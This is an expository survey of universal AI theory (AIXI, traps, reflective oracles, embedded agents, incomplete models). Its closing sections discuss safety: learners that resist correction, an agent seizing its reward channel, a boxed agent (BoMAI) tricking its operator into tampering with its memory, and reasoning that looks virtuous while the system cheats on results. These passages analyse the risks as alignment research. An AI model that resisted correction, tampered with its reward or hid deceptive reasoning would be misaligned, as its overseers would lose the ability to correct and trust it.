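An agent that cannot safely learn about traps on its own can learn about them from someone who already knows. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, Kosoy's main proposal for dealing with traps, the agent occasionally hands control to a human advisor and learns which actions are safe from what the advisor does. Mentee, the agent described in the previous section, works similarly, but its guarantee compares it with its mentor, whereas Kosoy aims for a regret bound, which compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment.

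The T/2 argument no longer holds in the two-button example if the agent has an advisor who knows which button is right. The advisor presses left in world X and right in world Y, so an agent that lets the advisor make the first press has zero regret in both worlds. If the advisor presses the wrong button with probability q, the expected regret is qT. An error rate of 1% therefore means an expected loss of 1% of all future reward, however long the agent goes on learning.

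To get her regret bound, Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes a catastrophic action and sometimes takes an optimal one. One reader asked why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. An advisor who acts sensibly when alone may not do so after taking over halfway through the AI's plan. If the AI has started to build a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors can't judge what is safe to do next.

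Kosoy's remedy was to have the advisor keep a diary of the reasoning behind each action. The AI learns to imitate the diary too, so whoever takes over can read the reasons for the previous steps. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, so the AI wouldn't either. This helps only if the written reasons are the real ones and the advisor can follow them. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raises a related worry, that a later version of the scheme still relies on people to behave well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated estimates of the chance of success.

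Kosoy accepts that testing cannot settle some questions about the long-term future, and that the AI must then rely on human judgement. She also admits that relying on an advisor may only move the problem elsewhere. Children can explore boldly because their parents keep them out of danger, and the parents learned from earlier generations, but the first generation had no one to learn from. Her tentative explanation is that a single person or small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, so humanity can learn from many separate lives. She notes that this is not reassuring when it comes to AI, which might give a small group that power.

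### Where the agenda stands

Traps were still among the agenda's open problems when Kosoy revised it in 2023. By then she could support her suspicion about computation with a hardness result, which shows that finding the Bayes-optimal policy can be intractable when there are traps, even with a few simple deterministic environments. It was also unclear what learnability or a rate of learning should mean in such cases. One of her proposals is an agent that starts with actions it knows to be safe and adds others only when its observations show that they are safe too.

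Excluding traps isn't enough for a good regret bound either. Suppose an agent earns nothing until it enters a password of 20 random bits, one bit per step, and can try again after each failure. This environment has no traps and is easy to describe, but the agent needs about half a million attempts on average, or roughly ten million steps. Each additional bit doubles the number of attempts. Regret therefore can't be bounded by a modest power of the environment's description length and diameter.

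Kosoy proposes separating the structure of an environment, which an intelligent agent should learn quickly, from random details such as the password, which nobody could work out by reasoning. The hope, not yet proved, is that the bound could then grow slowly with the amount of structure and exponentially with the amount of random detail. This seems a fair way to measure intelligence, since failing to guess a password isn't a sign of stupidity.

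The more recent results concern simpler settings. By April 2026, Kosoy had published a thesis on regret in a generalised kind of bandit and a joint paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Both use models that leave part of the environment unspecified, which are meant for worlds too complicated for the agent to describe in full. She had also proposed a form of prediction in which the learner may give several answers at once. In a bandit, a bad choice affects only that round, so regret bounds for bandits don't address traps.

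The closest recent result for environments with irreversible mistakes is the bound by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, which comes from outside the agenda. Like delegative reinforcement learning, it depends on a helper who already knows how to avoid the traps.

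## What if the true environment is not among those the agent considers?

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that the problem is realisable, meaning that the true environment μ belongs to the class the agent considers. When it doesn't, neither of the two main standards guarantees anything about how well the agent performs in μ. Asymptotic optimality requires convergence to optimal performance only in environments within the class. The average standard gives environments outside the class zero weight, so performance in μ doesn't affect an agent's score, and an agent that never earns any reward there could still have the highest possible score.

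### What the proofs need

The proof that an agent's estimate of its own value becomes accurate relies on the mixture ξ giving every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. This bound is trivial if w(μ) is zero. Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies and the proof for Inq both require the weight of μ to stay above some positive number. An optimistic agent may discard all its environments if μ is not among those it has kept.

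The agent's predictions still converge when the true environment is outside the class, as long as the mixture gives every history at least some fixed positive fraction of its true probability. Suppose the class contains an endless series of fair coin tosses, and the true environment outputs a particular string of 20 bits before it starts tossing. The coin-tossing environment in the class gives that string a probability of about one in a million and is exactly right from then on, so the agent's predictions still converge.

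When even this weaker condition fails, the agent can become very confident in false hypotheses. Suppose it considers only two coins, one that lands heads with probability 3/4 and one with probability 1/4, but the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about eight, so the agent's odds favour one of the two wrong hypotheses by over 6,000 to 1. Later it becomes just as confident in the other, and it keeps switching between them for ever.

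This also affects what the agent does. Suppose that at each step it can choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a bet on the next toss that pays 1 if it wins. It will bet unless it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, because it thinks it has at least a 62.5% chance of winning. The bet's true expected reward is 0.5, so at almost every step the agent gets 0.1 less on average than if it had taken the certain reward. There are no traps here and no need to explore, since the agent sees every toss whether or not it bets.

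### Why AIXI cannot consider a world with another AIXI

AIXI considers every computable environment, but a world that contains a second AIXI is not among them. No program can calculate AIXI's actions, and the first AIXI's observations depend on what the second does, so no program can calculate the probabilities of those observations either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI's predictions need not converge in such a world.

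The problem also arises for agents with limited computing power, so it matters even if our world is computable, as Leike argues, and therefore contains no AIXI. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts, so two equally powerful Bayesian agents usually can't predict each other.

Adding the missing agent to the class doesn't help. If the first agent considers the second one's policy, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change with them. The second agent's class may not contain this new policy. If we add it, the second agent's best policy may change as well, and so on. We need a class that already contains the best policies for agents whose beliefs are over that class.

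Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a known, infinitely repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Their proof requires each player to assign positive probability, a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use.

For a long time researchers knew only small examples of such classes. One is for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better under mutual cooperation than mutual defection. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal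 Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that adding just tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. Against an opponent who might be playing tit-for-tat, a player can do better by cooperating again after a defection, which none of the original strategies does.

### Reflective oracles

The 2016 solution uses a *reflective oracle*, the hypothetical device that also appeared in the proof for AIQI. A program can query it about whether a given program, which may itself use the same oracle, outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer.

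Random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Either definite answer would be wrong, because the program would output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

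Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. When a program might never produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or another. The class then contains its own universal mixture, because a program can find the required probabilities by querying the oracle with successive values of p.

The class also contains worlds in which other agents act optimally. To choose between two actions whose best attainable values are V₁ and V₂, an agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

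(V₁ − V₂ + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If V₁ is 0.6 and V₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the answer is yes, so the agent takes the first action. Simply calculating the two values to more and more decimal places would never settle a tie. The oracle settles it at random, and either action is then equally good.

A Bayesian agent that uses this class can therefore face other agents like itself and still have a grain of truth. The oracle isn't computable, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that approach the right ones, although nobody can tell how close any given answer is. Exact AIXI is not even limit-computable.

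The solution requires all the players to use the same oracle, so they are not independent. The shared oracle in effect settles in advance how their guesses about one another fit together. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* calls this assumption critical and finds it hard to justify for people, though perhaps less so for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

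### When do the agents reach an equilibrium?

If the players know the game, Bayesian agents with a grain of truth are enough. The 2016 paper stated this without a full proof. The 2025 extension proves it by constructing a suitable class of strategies, and also shows that the players needn't know that the others are Bayesian.

The result is surprising in a game such as matching pennies. Two players each choose a side of a coin, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random, but a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise. With a reflective oracle, players who care almost only about the next round still come to choose each side about half the time.

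This result is compatible with earlier work that seemed to exclude results like it. John Nachbar had proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition, which the oracle class violates, is that every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there. The counterpart must take only actions that the randomising strategy takes with at least some minimum probability. The oracle class contains a strategy that, at step t, uses the oracle to find what the t-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

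If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies and the dogmatic priors described earlier. The first player believes that it must repeat the pattern heads, heads, tails or lose all future reward. The second believes the same about always choosing heads. As a result, the first wins two rounds out of three and the second wins one. Either player could win every round against the other's pattern, the first by always choosing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither ever tries this, although both consider the true situation possible.

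Players who use Thompson sampling do reach an equilibrium. From each player's point of view, the game and the other players form a single environment that belongs to the oracle class, so each player's expected gap goes to zero. Once this expected gap is below 0.001, for example, there is at most a 1% chance that the player could gain 0.1 or more by changing its policy. When no player can gain more than ε this way, the policies form an *ε-Nash equilibrium*. For every ε above zero, the probability that they do approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

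The 2025 paper also requires the prior's weights to add up to exactly 1. The weights of the usual universal prior add up to less than 1, so an agent that tried to draw an environment from it would sometimes draw nothing.

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Leike notes that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up defecting forever, because that is an equilibrium. The gap is zero in a trap, so players who have ruined the game for everyone are also in equilibrium. The agents may also respond badly to moves that nobody makes, because they never learn what would follow those moves.

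### An agent that predicts its own actions

In all these results, the agent chooses its actions from outside the world, like someone playing a video game. A real machine is part of the world, and the same physical laws that produce its observations also produce its actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to build this into AIXI. The resulting agent, *joint AIXI*, applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if one program had generated both. It plans using the mixture's predictions of what follows each action.

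Such an agent treats its own action as evidence. If it presses a red button, it gives more weight to programs that predicted the press, and this changes what it expects to see next. AIXI updates its beliefs only on observations and rewards, so it learns nothing about the world from its own choice of action.

Joint AIXI's own behaviour is not computable, so the sequence it is trying to predict lies outside its class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume nothing about the actions and consider the worst case. They use a very simple environment in which the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never learns this rule, and the total probability it gives to the correct rewards falls to zero. Under AIXI's ordinary mixture, that probability never falls below the weight of this environment, whatever the actions.

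Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. We can remedy the failure by rescaling these probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. The mixture then learns every deterministic environment, however the actions are chosen. Nobody knows whether something similar is true for random environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

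These theorems show that joint AIXI lacks AIXI's guarantee that nothing the agent does can stop it from predicting a simple environment correctly. They don't establish that joint AIXI would behave badly, because the harmful action sequences are uncomputable and specially constructed, and joint AIXI might never produce one.

### Choosing the best news

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts from the same idea but restores the grain of truth. Its agents consider *universes*, each of which specifies both the agent's policy and its environment. To ensure that the class contains the true universe, the paper extends the reflective-oracle construction and introduces an alternative, a universal predictor that can reason about programs that use the predictor itself.

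The true universe now depends on the agent's beliefs, because changing the agent's prior changes its policy, and so changes the universe it has to predict. If the prior gives the resulting universe positive weight, the agent's predictions of its own actions and of everything else converge with probability 1.

What counts as the best action also changes. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as fixed always gains 1 by defecting. But suppose that the agent takes its own choice as evidence, and expects the opponent to make the same choice with probability 0.8. Then

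- cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so it cooperates. With these rewards, it does so whenever it expects a matching choice with probability above 3/4. Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*. The agent picks the action that it would be best news to learn it had taken, even if the action does not cause the good result.

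The paper argues that such expectations are reasonable, because agents often share a common origin or have arrived at the same solution to a problem. A preference for simple universes also favours them. If the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing an opponent that is a copy of the agent takes only a few more bits, whereas describing an unrelated opponent of the same complexity takes another 1,000. The paper measures the connection between policy and environment by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the separate weights of its policy and its environment. If the two are equal for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

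In a repeated game, these agents converge to what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is approximately optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected to the other agents' choices. They reach an *embedded equilibrium*, which is defined by the actual connections between their choices, only under further conditions.

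This is weaker than asymptotic optimality. Suppose an agent cooperates at every step because it believes that its partner's choices match its own, but the partner would cooperate whatever the agent did. The agent correctly predicts every time that both will cooperate, so it never learns that it could have received 3 at each step by defecting, instead of 2. It therefore always does worse than the best policy for its environment. These agents can now cooperate with copies of themselves, but whether their behaviour counts as optimal depends on their own beliefs.

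### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A larger class doesn't help if the world is too complicated for the agent to describe. The agent can instead use *incomplete models*, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, an incomplete model is a set of complete environments that share the described features. The model is true if the real environment is in the set.

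In a sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit may repeat the one before, while the odd-numbered bits may follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn the even-numbered bits of such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter's result about joint AIXI builds on this failure. An incomplete model can include the rule for the even-numbered bits and leave the odd-numbered bits open. An agent that knows this model can predict each odd-numbered bit by tossing a coin and each even-numbered bit by copying the previous one. If it earns 1 for each correct prediction, it averages 3/4 per step, even if an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits.

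This figure is the model's *minimax* guarantee, the most an agent can be sure of earning, however the things the model leaves open turn out. The minimax forecasting theorem extends the guarantee to an agent that doesn't know which of its models is true. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the guarantee of any true model on its list.

The argument for optimistic agents also works for a finite list of models like this one, each of which fixes a certain share of the bits by a rule. The agent follows the model with the highest guarantee among those that haven't yet made a wrong prediction. The model it settles on guarantees at least as much as any true model on the list. The agent earns at least that guaranteed average in the long run, even if the model it settled on is false but its predictions never fail.

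The agent is no longer guaranteed the best possible reward. If the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that none of its models describes, an agent that knew the pattern would earn 1 per step, but this agent may earn 3/4 per step forever without violating the theorem. The guarantee is only as good as the best true model the agent considers. A model that rules nothing out is always true, but it guarantees only 1/2 per step.

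Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* extends this approach from forecasting to acting. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across the possibilities its models leave open. The results include the regret bounds for bandits mentioned in the previous section. But acting brings back the earlier difficulties. If a model leaves open what an untried slot machine pays, the worst case is that it pays nothing, so the agent has no reason to try it. Traps also remain a problem, since an incomplete model can leave open whether a door leads to heaven or hell.

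### Is missing probability death or ignorance?

Universal mixtures already contain hypotheses that are incomplete in a limited way, because some programs stop producing output. No general method can identify and remove these programs, so the mixture has to include them. As a result, the probabilities the mixture assigns add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more reward.

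Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find no strong argument for linking the end of a program's output to the agent's death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next, so a program that stops producing output represents every possible continuation of the history. To turn this into a single value, they use the *Choquet integral*, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, which here equals the lowest expected value over all those continuations.

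Often the change makes no difference. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the value they define then equals the usual one. AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore already assumes the worst continuation wherever its programs stop.

The two interpretations differ when the worst possible reward is not 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends before the reward arrives with probability one half. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2.

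| Policy | Value if silence is death | Value if silence is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If silence means death, the agent should take the safe action. If it means ignorance, the agent should take the risk, because the lowest possible reward is 1 and each missing step is therefore worth at least that much. When rewards lie between −1 and 0, the two interpretations have the opposite effects. The agent may then seek death because it ends a series of losses, whereas ignorance includes the possibility of losing 1 at every later step.

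Under the average standard, two people who agree on the prior, the rewards and the discounting could therefore still rank policies differently because they disagree about what a silent program means. Treating silence as ignorance has a technical advantage, since a program can then approximate a policy's value from below in some cases where this is impossible under the other interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest finding a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

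A program that stops producing output can also represent only one kind of ignorance, because it makes no predictions about any later bits. It can't leave the odd-numbered bits open and still predict the even-numbered ones, which an agent would need to do in a world it only partly understands.

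## What does the choice of standard mean for capabilities and alignment research?

Nobody can run AIXI or Inq. Real systems have limited data and computing power, and the world is too complicated for them to describe in full. Drawing lessons about real AI from either standard therefore requires a further argument that connects the ideal agent to real systems.

### What each standard implies about a finite system

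A convergence theorem doesn't show what an agent can do by a given date. No computable policy is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the guarantee for that class doesn't apply to any agent that anyone could build.

The averaged score applies to finite systems, since every program that chooses actions has one, and it gives early rewards the most weight. But nobody can calculate it, and Leike and Hutter call it "entirely subjective" because it depends on the prior. Two systems with the same score may also be good at quite different things.

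A rate of convergence would be more informative. Ebtekar and Cohen prove one for their "golden handcuffs" agent, which defers to mentors when its prospects look poor. They measure how far the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's at each step. The sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the average shortfall goes to zero.

But the constants in this bound are enormous. Suppose there is one mentor, γ is 0.99, the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the agent allows for rewards as low as −10. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds it, which takes about 75 trillion steps. If the agent allows for rewards as low as −10,000, it takes about 2 × 10³¹ steps. The agent may learn much sooner, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

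### Better priors or more exploration

The choice of standard affects whether research focuses on exploration or on the prior. Apart from technical conditions, the convergence theorems hold for any prior that gives the true environment a positive weight, so they give no reason to prefer one such prior to another. Convergence depends instead on whether the agent explores enough. For an agent that maximises average performance, the prior determines even how much exploration is worthwhile, so the way to improve the agent is to give it a better prior.

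Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that every learner needs some initial preference among hypotheses. In their example, an unknown rule assigns a number from 0 to 18 to each number in the same range, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, so the observations alone don't favour the answer most people would guess, which is 0. Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the need for an initial preference, because guessing what kind of rule will come next is also a learning problem. Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems.

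Their solution is Solomonoff's method, except that the programs in the mixture may consult everything the learner already has access to, such as its stored files or a copy of the web. They call these resources the learner's *information vantage point*. A hypothesis gets a high weight if it is easy to specify using them. For instance, the text of *Hamlet* takes only a few words to specify for someone who knows where to find a copy.

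Performance here is measured by log loss, so a predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that arrives loses log₂(1/p) bits. Up to a constant, the modified method's total loss exceeds any rival's by at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks. For example, if a 500-bit command is enough to download a rival predictor, the method falls behind it by at most about 500 bits in total, or 0.0005 bits per prediction over a million predictions. A rival can do much better only if its code contains a lot of information that is unavailable from the vantage point, such as next year's sports results.

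This is a good answer to the complaint that universal priors depend on an arbitrary machine, because a learner with access to a more suitable machine can include it in the vantage point. But this answer assumes unlimited computation. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind current language models. No computable predictor has a comparable guarantee, since another predictor that runs at about the same speed can outperform it by an unlimited margin.

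The theorem also covers only prediction. An agent needs information about actions it hasn't taken, and a vantage point helps only if it contains some of that information. A system that has read about poisons can learn that they are dangerous without tasting them, but its reading may not help with a danger that nobody has encountered.

### Generalising around traps

Such dangers are central to the case made in 2026 for studying AIXI as a safety problem. Its main advocate, Cole Wyeth, runs AIXI Labs, a small non-profit whose other core researchers are Hutter and Ebtekar. In its July 2026 launch announcement, AIXI Labs argued that textbook reinforcement learning leaves out catastrophe by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, and so can't address what the group considers the main question, which is how to teach an agent to act competently and somewhat independently without letting it corrupt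 the teaching. The group thinks the answer depends on how the agent generalises around traps. Kosoy also treats traps as a central open problem, but looks for a bound on regret.

Wyeth (2026), in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, sets out the reasoning in more detail.

1. Nobody can write down exactly what it means for a machine to serve a particular person. If the definition is "whoever has access to this terminal", the machine could seize the terminal and become its own master.
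2. The machine therefore has to learn what serving that person means. People want different things in different circumstances, so passive examples are probably not enough, and the machine has to act and observe the results.
3. Learning in this way requires competence, and a sufficiently competent learner can interfere with attempts to correct it.
4. Engineers normally deal with fragile learning by trying a system, seeing what goes wrong and repairing it. That stops working once a failure can prevent the repair.

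Wyeth connects this with the theorem that a strongly optimal agent must eventually try everything. Humans avoid most traps without exploring them because they start with suitable biases, such as the pain and disgust that keep them away from sharp objects and infections. Developers will select powerful AI systems for biases that help the systems survive and be useful, but such biases needn't protect people. If a system disables its developers' means of correcting it, this is a trap for the developers but not for the system.

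The definitions in this field count a situation as a trap only if its reward is low. If an agent takes control of its reward signal and receives 1 at every later step, its value is 1, its gap is zero and its regret stops growing. This can only raise its averaged score. All three standards therefore count this as a success, even if it is a catastrophe for everyone else. They measure how well an agent obtains reward, so they can support a safety argument only if something else ensures that high-reward behaviour is also safe.

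Wyeth's argument is informal, and he says he would have liked it to contain more mathematics. He doesn't prove that caring about people must come after competence, or that every competent learner will resist correction. He also describes his forum posts as less settled than his papers, and says the discussion often changes his mind.

### A safety guarantee that holds only in the limit

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) made a more formal proposal in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their idealised agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), should eventually have no reason to seek power in the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. BoMAI tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so that reward is already fixed by the time BoMAI's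 actions can affect anything outside.

BoMAI learns from a separate human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes with a probability proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn. Mentee uses a similar rule. With probability 1, BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, to within any chosen margin, and the probability that the mentor takes over goes to zero.

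The sealed room isn't enough to make BoMAI safe, because BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room. It might consider two models of where its reward comes from. In one, the reward is the number the operator types. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody might change after the door opens. The two models predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory. Ordinary experience can't distinguish the models, so BoMAI's prior has to give more weight to the harmless one.

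Cohen and colleagues build the prior from programs whose memory is limited during an episode but unlimited between episodes. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's weight by a constant β, which is less than 1. A model in which events outside affect the current reward should need extra memory to track them during the episode, so a small β should make such models unlikely.

A model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on any outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause. BoMAI's safety theorem is that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has three parts.

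1. BoMAI plans with whichever model is currently most probable. With probability 1, that model eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's own behaviour to within any chosen accuracy.
2. If the true model starts with more than 1,000 times the combined weight of all models that need more memory, the chance that one of those keeps returning as the most probable is below 0.1%. A small enough β makes this ratio as large as one likes.
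3. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. If this is right, the models that remain must be benign.

The third part is an assumption, and they have little evidence for it. They found that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rises with the size of the environment, but this supports only the general idea that modelling more takes more memory.

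Even if the assumption is true, the theorem doesn't put a bound on how long BoMAI takes to become harmless. It would still hold if BoMAI were dangerous for a million episodes and harmless from then on. An agent can make up for a slow start later, but one successful attempt to seize power could be irreversible. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and an ambitious agent might arrange such tampering before it reaches the limit.

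A stricter penalty on memory makes eventual safety more probable, but it might also prolong the dangerous period. With β = 0.001, the penalty alone favours a crude model that needs 100 fewer cells than the true one by a factor of 10³⁰⁰, and it takes about 1,000 bits of evidence to cancel that advantage. Until then, BoMAI may plan with the crude model, and the assumption about memory doesn't ensure that inaccurate models are benign.

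Cohen and colleagues say they can make only informal claims about BoMAI's behaviour before the limit. They expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its reward, since the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. To make an elaborate plan for the outside world, BoMAI would need detailed knowledge of a place it never observes directly, and that knowledge should take longer to acquire. This order of learning is plausible but unproven, and it matters more for safety than the theorem does.

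Guarantees about the near future are easier to obtain. Ebtekar and Cohen note that, under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's confidence that all its future rewards will be non-negative may grow more slowly than any computable function. Confidence about the reward at a single later step usually comes much sooner. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and never gives negative rewards. Then the expected number of steps at which the agent assigns at least a 10% chance to a missing or negative reward ten steps later is at most about 6,900.

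Their safety theorem also applies from the first step at which the agent pursues reward. That seems much more valuable than safety in the limit, even if the agent has to give up some harmless actions.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

BoMAI's designers assume that it pursues reward. In a discussion of Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* (2026), one commenter made this assumption the main objection to AIXI, calling AIXI "blind to inner alignment". *Inner alignment* is the question of whether a trained system really pursues the objective its training rewarded. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so the question seems never to arise.

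Wyeth replied that something similar can happen to AIXI. It has to learn what determines its rewards, and a bad prior can make it stick to a wrong theory. He thinks the result may look a lot like *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

For example, suppose people reward a robot for collecting coins, and every coin in its training rooms lies by the east wall. A trained network might learn to go to the east wall and ignore coins elsewhere. AIXI could behave the same way if its prior gave a 90% probability to a world where going anywhere else ends all reward. If half the later rooms also have their coin by the east wall, AIXI keeps getting enough reward there that it never risks going elsewhere, so it never collects the other coins.

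But the two failures need different remedies. A single reward elsewhere would correct AIXI's behaviour, as with other dogmatic threats. A network that has learned to pursue the east wall may accurately represent where the rewards are and still go to the wall. Wyeth grants that we can't be sure trained systems are trying to maximise reward, although he doubts that the line between goals and beliefs is always clear.

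Wyeth also considers alignment researcher Alex Turner's objection that reward shapes a system's behaviour without becoming its goal. He worries that a system might stop pursuing reward when it moves from training to use, when it begins to reflect on its nature, or when circumstances separate reward from a substitute it really preferred. After talking to Cohen, he takes the last two less seriously. He argues that dangerous systems are dangerous because they generalise well, so if a mere change of date could overturn a system's goals, one might expect it to ruin the system's abilities too.

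This argument doesn't seem strong enough. Training works against a loss of ability that shows up in training, because it lowers reward, but not against a substitute goal that has always led to the same behaviour and so the same reward. By the No Free Lunch argument, only the system's initial biases can then determine whether it pursues reward or the substitute, and nobody has shown that they favour reward. Wyeth says he doesn't know whether a superintelligent system would have to be aligned to reward as AIXI is. In a later comment, someone who appears to be Cohen adds that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but doubts that it is a likely problem for highly advanced agents.

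Wyeth admits that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. The theorems leave constant factors unspecified, and he thinks these would probably spoil an attempt to give a machine the right values. A forecaster can tolerate 1,000 extra mistakes, but a powerful machine's mistakes about what people value might be impossible to correct. He therefore looks for guarantees that hold regardless of constant factors, which tend to be about keeping an agent under control while it asks for clarification.

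### Do powerful agents approach AIXI?

AIXI Labs believes that agents trained by reward over long periods approach "some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. They call this a motivating claim that needs more rigour, and they aren't sure how such agents approach AIXI or how close they get. They don't yet know how to model an agent that reasons about its own improvement, or how limits on computation affect its preference for simple hypotheses.

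The evidence so far concerns prediction more than action. Ebtekar and colleagues review it and leave several gaps open.

| Step towards the conjecture | What researchers have established |
|---|---|
| Networks favour simple functions | A proof that functions a narrow network can compute fill a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible settings |
| Networks favour short programs in general | Open |
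| Practical training preserves this preference | Open |
| A network can learn to imitate Solomonoff's method | Experiments with data from random programs that had a time limit |
| Reward training turns good predictors into agents like AIXI | Conjecture |

Even in the experiments with random programs, the No Free Lunch argument implies that training data alone can't explain why the networks do well on new inputs. Part of the explanation must therefore lie in biases the networks had before training.

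The phrase "some version of AIXI" also needs a restriction on the prior, because a dogmatic prior would otherwise let almost any behaviour fit the conjecture. The choice of ideal matters too, since an agent approaching AIXI might stop exploring, unlike one approaching strong optimality.

A commenter on the launch announcement found it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think that AI systems trained by today's popular methods will approach it, because AIXI solves a different problem. AIXI's goal is to maximise reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal of what they want.

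This makes no difference in a simple computer game, where the agent is too weak to cheat. In more complicated settings, an agent that maximises reward may take over the source of the reward and ignore what the reward was meant to convey. Developers have settled on pretraining followed by short episodes of reward training, with a fairly secure reward channel. The commenter expects them to keep this approach because it conveys their wishes fairly well, and to extend it only in ways that still do so. On this view, the right model is an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to help a person whose wishes it has to infer. A comment on *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* similarly objects that a safe AI should care about the future only through what humans would want.

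In his posts, Wyeth replies that he expects developers to train systems on longer tasks and to keep training them during use, which would bring them closer to AIXI's situation. He also thinks assistance games move the difficulty elsewhere, because they assume either that the person is perfectly rational or that somebody can specify exactly how the person departs from rationality. Developers could give richer feedback by rewarding each step of a system's reasoning, but he doubts that this alone could train a powerful reasoner. If they also reward results, the system may learn to produce virtuous-looking thoughts while cheating on the results.

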